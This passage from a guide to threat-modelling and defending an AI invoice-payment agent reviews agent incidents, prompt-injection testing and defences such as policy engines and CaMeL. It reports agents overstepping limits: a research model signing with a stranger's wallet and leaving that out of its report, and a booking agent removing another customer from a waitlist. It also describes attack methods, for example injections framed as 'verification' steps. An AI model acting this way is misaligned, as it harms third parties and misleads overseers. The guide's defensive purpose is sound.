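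For the invoice agent, the equivalent of the genuine site is the bank account details already on file. They are a reliable reference only if the agent can't overwrite them.

### Harm with no attacker

Agents can also exceed their task when nobody is trying to mislead them. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued an alert about an AI assistant that a person had used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer, who had no connection with the agent, off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

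The same thing can happen with money. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. An invoice agent could face a similar conflict if told to check every supplier and also clear the backlog by Friday, and might add an unknown supplier to the records so the invoice can go through.

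An agent may use funds it was not given, as a case at OpenAI shows. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal research model was updating a trading application on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose tokens have no real value. The model needed tokens for transaction fees but had no funded wallet. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, it searched for accounts linked to publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses, found one with enough tokens and used that account's key to sign the transaction. In its reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. Its final report did not mention the borrowed account. OpenAI did not discover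 the incident until 25 September.

No real money was lost, but the case suggests that the first step of the threat model, listing what an agent can spend, should cover every account whose credentials the agent could find, such as a password in an old email or a key in a shared folder.

### Agents that have lost real money

Most public cases of agents losing money involve cryptocurrency wallets. In May 2026 an attacker took 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The service Bankr ran the wallet, and its bot made transactions in response to posts on X.

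BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its tools for transferring money. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, and Bankr's bot treated it as a command and sent the tokens. The attack did not involve a stolen key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* observes that in cases like this a model can be doing ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority. Decoding Morse code is harmless unless another program treats the result as a payment order. CryptoSlate lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as the relevant controls.

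Bankr said about 80% of the money came back and the rest was in dispute. AMBCrypto reported estimates that 80% to 88% was returned under public pressure, but noted that official statements had not fully confirmed the details.

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away far more than a user had asked for. Its creator, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. A user on X then asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent its entire holding of the new token, which ForkLog values at about $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts the figure at about $442,000 and adds that the recipient sold some of the tokens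 for about $40,000.

Observers quoted by Whale Alert suspected that the error involved decimals or the interface, while The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes it to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance. Either way, the user's story can explain why the agent sent something but not why it sent so much. A threat model that covered only attackers would have missed the error behind most of the loss.

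In another case, the attacker may have bypassed the model's reasoning. In March 2025 aixbt, an X account that presents itself as an AI crypto trader, lost 55.5 ETH, worth about $100,000. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the account first posted that someone had "baited" it into sending the money. A person affiliated with the project instead blamed an intruder who had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text, so investigators would need the dashboard's logs to establish what happened. If the affiliate is right, this was an ordinary break-in, and the dashboard belongs in the threat model alongside the inbox.

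These cases are a skewed sample. Blockchain transfers are public, so anyone can spot a strange one, but a company whose agent pays a false invoice by bank transfer can keep quiet about it. All three cases were also sudden. Mao and colleagues conclude, from real incidents and constructed scenarios, that the most damaging campaigns often consist of small steps that each look plausible. Thefts like that are less likely to make the news because fewer people notice them.

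### How this compares with ordinary invoice fraud

Known losses by agents are far smaller than losses from fraud against people. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. In this type of fraud, criminals impersonate or take over a business email account, often to redirect a payment. Far fewer agents than people can make payments, and nobody publishes a loss rate per payment for either group, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are safer.

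The methods used to defraud people and agents overlap a great deal. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid an invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024. The email came from the supplier's genuine address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The invoice fooled the accounts team without any hidden text, and it could have fooled an agent in the same way.

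A criminal who knows which model a company's agent uses can test hundreds of versions of an invoice on a private copy of the agent and send only the one that works. With a clerk, the criminal has to guess what that person will believe, and each failed attempt may raise suspicion. However, ordinary software can compare every invoice with its purchase order, even when a busy clerk might skip the check.

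Recovery depends more on the payment method than on who was deceived. The Australian firm's bank recouped most of the money. Security Point Break (2026) reports that IC3's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million, or 58%. A larger share of the Grok wallet's money came back, but only because the attacker chose to return it. A company that pays by bank transfer has a real chance of recovering stolen money if it reports the theft quickly, but it can't count on that.

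### The threat table for the invoice agent

Nobody has good figures for how often each attack occurs, so the likelihood ratings are judgements. "High" means ordinary fraud or mistakes could cause the loss. "Medium" means attackers have tried the method on live systems, or another agent has lost money in a similar way. "Low" means the threat is known mainly from research or would require unusual access.

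Hidden instructions are the hardest threat to rate. Google looked for them in a public archive of web pages, with 2–3 billion crawled per month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks. The scan didn't cover email, and Google left social media for a separate study. Google also had to weed out many research papers and articles that only discussed injections.

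Other attempts are more serious. Zscaler found websites posing as software documentation, with hidden text that presented a $3 payment as a routine step. In a test with no real money, 4 of 26 models paid. The cryptocurrency address on one site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from other scams. Zscaler's findings and the invoice email that Barracuda reported support a rating of medium.

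The most the company can lose depends on whether the comparison of invoices with purchase orders still works. If it does, a thief who forges an invoice for a real order can take at most what the company owes that supplier, which is $80,000 in a month for the largest one. An attack that corrupts the comparison can empty the account of its $1.2 million. A lost decimal point could also do this, since it would turn an invoice for $9,200.00 into a payment of $920,000, and one for $12,000.00 into a payment of the full $1.2 million. The freight surcharge added 23% to its order. If the largest supplier added that much to every order, the company would lose about $18,500 in a month, and over $220,000 in a year if nobody noticed.

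The table covers one month and lists the most likely threats first, with larger losses first within each likelihood rating. Six of the ten threats have the same maximum loss because nothing outside the model limits what the agent can spend. A spending limit would reduce all six, even if the company guessed wrong about which was most likely.

| Threat | Who can cause it | Likelihood | Maximum loss | Basis for the rating |
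|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice or false bank details, with no instruction | A thief using a supplier's mailbox | High | $80,000 | Business email compromise |
| Agent misunderstands its task and pays disputed invoices | Nobody | High | $80,000 | Gym and Davos cases |
| Inflated invoice with a false explanation | A real supplier | High | $18,500 | Needs no technical skill |
| Hidden instruction that changes the goal, tool or parameters | Anyone who can email an invoice | Medium | $1.2 million | Barracuda and Zscaler examples |
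| Instruction passed on by another agent, if the company adds one | Anyone who can write to that agent | Medium | $1.2 million | Grok wallet |
| Misuse of the agent's login or settings | An intruder or employee | Medium | $1.2 million | aixbt |
| Wrong amount through an error with decimals | Nobody | Medium | $1.2 million | Lobstar Wilde |
| Poisoned tool description | Whoever maintains the tool | Low | $1.2 million | Requires access to the tool |
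| False note saved in a supplier record | Anyone who can email an invoice | Low | $1.2 million | Known mainly from research |
| Confidential prices leaked in a payment reference | A payee who can email an invoice | Low | No direct loss | Requires a hijacked agent and a payment |

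## Testing how easily the agent can be hijacked

The threat table lists a hidden instruction in an invoice as a medium risk, a judgement based on attacks on other people's systems. The company can learn more by attacking its own agent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on who writes the attacks, how many attempts they get and which safeguards are running, so the percentage is hard to interpret without those details.

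### Building the test

AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich, is a useful model for these tests. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking), each with its own tools. In every scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads while doing it contains an attack meant to give it a different task. CAISI, which used AgentDojo for its own experiments, counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

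The company could test the invoice agent in five steps:

1. Copy the agent into a test system with the same model, standing instructions and tools, but replace the payment tool with one that only records the orders it receives.
2. Choose the attacker's goals from the threat table, such as putting a new bank account on file, inflating a payment or leaking a competitor's price in a payment reference.
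3. Write attacks into copies of real invoices and emails, and into the product descriptions on purchase orders. Mix these with genuine invoices.
4. Count successes from the system's records. An agent may write that it ignored a suspicious note when it has already changed the supplier's account.
5. Count how many genuine invoices the agent pays correctly, with and without attacks in the batch.

The last step is necessary because an agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a new filter cuts the attack success rate from 4% to 1%, but the agent then completes only 88% of genuine invoices, down from 97%. Out of 600 genuine invoices a month, staff would have to handle 72 by hand instead of 18. The company might accept that, but it needs both figures to decide. The genuine invoices should include some with harmless instructions, such as "please quote reference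 4471 when paying", because a filter is most likely to block those by mistake.

Testers should report a separate success rate for each attacker goal. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks varied widely in both success rate and potential harm. If attacks on the invoice agent's payment references succeed 10% of the time and attacks on bank accounts succeed 2% of the time, the 6% average doesn't show the rate for bank accounts, which matters most.

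A hijacking test also misses the harm an agent can do with no attacker present. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a separate test for this. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources, and GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, against 38.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions on when to ask the user for approval reduced the rates to 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The company deploying the agent could add similar tasks of its own, such as handling a disputed invoice with a late fee approaching, and report the results separately from the hijacking rate.

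### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks every time, which makes it inexpensive, repeatable and good for comparing two versions of an agent. But developers can train a model to resist published attacks, and a thief can write a new invoice if the first one fails. In an adaptive test, the attackers study the agent and its defences, see what fails and change their approach.

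CAISI's hijacking exercise, published in January 2025, tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute organised a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team used a random sample of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks, then measured them on tasks it had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

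The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including banking, although the team had designed them for the workspace. Real attackers may succeed without knowing much about a company's systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% success rate shouldn't be applied to current models. But the rise from 11% is still a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured with old attacks.

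Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in published research. They attacked 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

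Two of the defences change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. When Nasr and colleagues tested these defences with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attacks' success rates were as low as 1%. They then ran an automated search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most successful attacks, and the success rate rose above 95% against both defences.

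One successful attack presented the malicious actions as a security check that the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. An attacker could use the same trick in an invoice, claiming that the company must "verify" the supplier by entering a new account number before it pays. Reminding the agent to pay the invoice doesn't help much, because the false check looks like a step towards paying it.

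Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers in this study a great deal of computing power, which a thief may lack, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail at all. They also tested each defence alone, while a company can combine several. A thief might not make that much effort to redirect one $9,200 payment, but the $1.2 million in the invoice agent's account would justify a much larger effort.

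CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. More capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not vice versa. A company that uses a cheaper model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on more resistant ones.

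A small company can still run an adaptive test. It could hire a red team for a few days, provide the agent's standing instructions and a description of every safeguard, and let the team see how the agent responds to each attempt. The company should hold back some invoices for the final measurement, as CAISI did with its tasks, and record how many attempts the team needed before its first success.

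### Results for current models

Attack success rates for the best models have fallen a long way since these studies. Two of the most useful comparisons come from Gray Swan, a security company whose benchmark includes attacks meant to trigger unauthorised payments. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported results on it, but with different sets of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), while OpenAI used 1,810. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

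The other results come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that inserts attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, the security vendor behind the benchmark, ran every model at medium reasoning effort and labels the results "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each case. The last column gives GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the same test for comparison.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol |
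|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | k=5 | 2.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | k=5 | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | k=5 | 7.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | k=5 | 10.0% | 33.3% |
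| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | k=5 | 10.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 20% to 33% depending on the test, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%, which come from different sets of attacks, don't show which model is safer. Even within FrontierBreach, the order of the leading models is partly uncertain. PromptArmor gives margins of error of 4.2 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, both larger than the gap between the two models. The differences across the whole list are much clearer. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5, so a company choosing a model for its agent has good reason to check how easily that model can be hijacked.

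OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, which implies an attack success rate of 0.21% per attempt. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. That may partly explain why Astra did so much better on this test than on the outside benchmarks.

Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's Auto Mode turned on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%, worse than Sonnet 5's 0.93%. The zero rate applies to Anthropic's products with both layers running, so a company that connects Opus 5 to its own payment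 software can't assume it will get the same result.

How easily an agent can be hijacked also depends on the environment it works in. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that reads invoices and calls a payment tool works in a different environment from either of these, so the company can use published figures to shortlist models but still has to test its own agent.

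Models increasingly suspect that they are in a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, which would make the measured hijacking rate too low. Realistic supplier names, amounts and email threads should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

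### Small rates and repeated attempts

An attacker can send many invoices at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still 9.5%.

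Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. When an attacker repeats the same attacks, it usually overestimates the chance of at least one success, because some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never do. If one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 always fail, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times then has only a 1% chance of any success, far below the formula's 63%, but if they pick the attack that works, all 100 attempts will succeed.

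In tests, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate, but by less than they would have if each attempt were independent. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. VentureBeat reports that the rate for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate without safeguards started at 17.8%, so independent attempts would have passed 99% by the 24th.

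Working backwards with the formula can also greatly underestimate the success rate of a single attempt. From a 78.6% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, the formula gives a rate of about 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the single-attempt rate VentureBeat reported.

When attackers learn from their failures, p rises as they discard what doesn't work, so the formula gives too low a figure. For a company deciding how far to trust its agent, that is more dangerous than too high a figure. If an attacker practises on a private copy of the agent, the company won't see the failures, and the first invoice the attacker sends it may already have a high chance of success.

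### When every attack fails

If the company runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate all 300 attacks would fail about one time in 20. In general, after n failed attacks and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. The company would need about 3,000 trials without a success to bring that limit down to 0.1%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which puts the upper limit at 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial.

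Repeating the same attacks weakens the result. If the 300 trials consist of 30 different invoices run ten times each, and each invoice gives the same outcome every time, the company effectively has only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%. The testing budget is usually better spent on new attacks than on more runs of old ones, though a few repeats will show how much the agent's behaviour varies.

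Even 3,000 varied trials set an upper limit on the hijacking rate only for the kinds of attack tested. That limit doesn't cover methods the red team didn't think of.

### What a result can justify

A successful attack is the clearest result, because it proves that a weakness exists and gives the company something to fix. Running the same attacks on two models, or on one agent with and without a filter, can justify a choice of model or a decision about whether to use the filter. If a skilled red team fails after a week with full knowledge of the defences, the company has reason to think a similar attacker would struggle. That might justify letting an agent that only drafts payments start making small ones.

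A low attack success rate does not by itself justify a high spending limit, because the damage depends on what the agent can do once it is hijacked. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has nearly a one in ten chance of succeeding at least once, and one success could empty the invoice agent's account. The company therefore still needs limits on the agent's tools and payments.

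### When to test again

The company should repeat the test after changing the model, the tools, the standing instructions or the safeguards, or after adding a source of text such as a supplier portal.

Models in the same family may differ in how well they resist hijacking. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's result for Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra. If the result comes from the same internal test as Astra's 99.79%, attacks succeed nearly 14 times as often against Sol. A company that tested its agent with Astra and then switched to Sol to save money could face a much higher rate of successful attacks than it had measured.

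Newer models can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but placed it between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Mythos 5's sister model, Fable 5, on coding tasks with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline.

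GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, needs its own test for similar reasons. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe a decline in the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust how it handles high-risk requests. They also describe more signs that the model recognises tests. Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, but weaker resistance to one is a good reason to check resistance to the other.

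A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch. The company should record the exact version it tested and, where the provider allows it, keep using that version until it has tested the next one.

For each retest, the company can start by rerunning every attack that has worked before, along with the genuine invoices. This quickly shows whether an old weakness has returned or the agent has become less useful, and it may be enough after a small change to the standing instructions. The company should also run a new round of adaptive attacks whenever the agent gets a new model or tool, and periodically even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers can find new methods.

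## Limiting the agent's tools and data

Since testing can't rule out a successful injection, the company should limit which tools and data a hijacked agent could use. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on today's language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

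The hypothetical procurement agent described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had no such restrictions. The organisation gave it broad access to reduce friction, reviewed its permissions only once, at deployment, and let other agents trust its output. An attacker who compromised a minor tool connected to the agent could therefore use the agent's access to the finance system to approve payments, without breaking into that system directly.

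### Reducing what the tools can do

The work starts with an inventory of every tool, what it can do and how much of that the job requires. The invoice agent's tools can do far more than they need to:

| Tool | What it can do now | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Read all mail | Read one invoice at a time from a dedicated mailbox |
| Purchase orders | Return whole records, including text that suppliers wrote | Return an order's supplier, amount and delivery status |
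| Supplier records | Read and change anything | Nothing. Payment software looks up the account, and only employees can change it |
| Payments | Send any amount to any account, with any reference | Request payment of a given invoice against a given order |

A tool that only needs to read data should not be able to change it. If a tool that looks up purchase orders connects through a read-only database account, the database will reject any change, however the model words its call.

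Narrowing a tool's parameters can matter as much as removing a tool. The model currently fills in the account, the amount and the payment reference. With a narrower tool, it would identify only an invoice and an order, and ordinary software would fill in the rest. A hijacked agent could not then enter an attacker's account number or leak a competitor's prices in the payment reference.

General tools undo this work because each one allows many different actions. A shell, for example, can run any command on a computer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file-organising assistant that commits in advance to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Open web access is also risky because a request for a web page can carry stolen data in the address. If the invoice agent needs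 exchange rates, the company should give it a tool that returns only exchange rates.

The company should also isolate the runtime, the environment in which the agent's software runs. A sandbox can block access to shared folders, stored passwords and every outside system except the few the agent needs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, points out that an injection with limited impact in a tight sandbox could cause a serious leak if the agent had broad access to files and credentials.

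A sandbox can't prevent misuse of a connection that it has to allow. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of outgoing email, where an injected instruction can make an agent send confidential data in a plausible message. The invoice agent has to reach the bank, so a sandbox alone would let a fraudulent payment through.

### Checking each call in a policy engine

A policy engine is ordinary software, outside the model, that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. For the invoice agent, it might allow a payment only if the invoice and the order name the same supplier, the order is unpaid, the warehouse has recorded the delivery and the amount is within the company's limits. The engine doesn't consider the model's reasons for making the call, so an invoice that persuades the model to pay must still meet these conditions.

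Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds such checks into the software that runs agents. Being able to see a tool doesn't give a model permission to use it. A call goes ahead only if the agent has permission for that resource, the action falls within the current task, a policy or a person approves it, and the agent has enough budget left. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. The software makes these checks at the point where it accesses the resource, because an agent might get around a check in an outer layer. Zhang's evaluation of 33 tasks found no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. Zhang claims that the system limits what a manipulated agent can affect, not that it eliminates prompt injection.

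The company can test its policy engine without a language model. A tester acts as a fully hijacked agent, sends the most damaging calls possible with the agent's credentials and checks that the engine refuses them. Unlike an attack success rate, the result doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

The rules also need maintenance. Tallam and Miller warn that organisations with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, and they recommend managing them centrally in a dedicated policy language. The rules are much easier to maintain when the agent has few tools.

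### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tools that look safe separately can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack. Willison prefers this to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

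Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

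The invoice agent has all three, and removing any of them is awkward. The company could accept invoices only from known suppliers, but criminals sometimes break into a real supplier's mailbox, as they did in the Australian construction case. It can't remove the agent's access to sensitive systems, because the payment account is one. It could let the agent draft payments for a person to send, but someone would have to approve 600 a month. It could also divide the job between two agents, so that the one that reads invoices can't pay and the one that pays never reads them.

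Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. The rule limits the worst effects of prompt injection, but an agent that follows it can still make mistakes, and a person can still approve a bad action without checking it.

### A quarantined model that returns typed fields

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes how to split an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes information between them.

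A summary from the quarantined model could repeat the attacker's instruction, so the controller must never pass it to the privileged model. Willison allows the controller to pass on a category that the quarantined model chose from a fixed set, as long as the controller first checks that the category is in the set. The controller stores any other output under a label such as $VAR1. The privileged model can then write "display $VAR1 to the user" without seeing what $VAR1 contains.

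Typed fields work much like fixed categories. A typed field accepts only values of a certain form, such as a date or a positive number, so the controller would reject "use the new bank account" as a due date. Free-text fields don't give this protection. Even an invoice number can be risky if it allows letters and hyphens, because "APPROVED-PAY-TODAY" would fit. The controller can store the supplier's invoice number under a label and give the privileged model a number that the controller generates instead.

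Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the design to an assistant that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most be wrongly classified as an invoice, and an attacker could get the same result by using an actual invoice. Reading each file separately also prevents one file from affecting how the others are classified.

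Willison himself called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The design would also fail if a single programming mistake let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

### CaMeL

A quarantined model can return a value that has the right format but is false. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose email address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. A typed field accepts this address because it is a valid email address, and the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

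CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. This fixes the possible tool calls before the system reads any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it.
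3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It may allow an email to a trusted address, for example, and ask the user about an unknown one.

For the invoice agent, a careless program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice(message)
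details = quarantined_model("Extract order number, amount, account", invoice)
order   = look_up_order(details.order_number)
pay(order, details.amount, details.account)
```

The tag on `details.account` records that the account number came from an email. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier records, the interpreter does not run the last line, even if the number looks genuine.

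*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this kind of design mathematically. When the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call. It can only make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

The policy therefore has to deal with wrong answers, and a good policy is hard to write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the whole program before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, the model receives an example of how and tries to fix the program. One sample rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Applied literally, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, because the amount on an invoice always comes from outside. The company would need an exception for amounts that match the order, and every exception could let false data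 through.

#### Security and usefulness in tests

CaMeL's original results, published in 2025, came from the AgentDojo benchmark. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all injection attacks with comparable task performance, while Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of tasks.

Later tests have confirmed CaMeL's security, but its effect on task completion varied widely. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers were promoting SecureClaw and had adapted CaMeL's code for the comparison, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL reduced the completion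 rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so a company that adds them might see a larger drop.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or add warnings, partly because it writes long programs (*ToolFence*, 2026). A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for invoices due in 30 days.

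#### Attacks that remain

Using CaMeL for each agent in a system doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, one that queried a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, and its new plan included emailing the data to the outside address.

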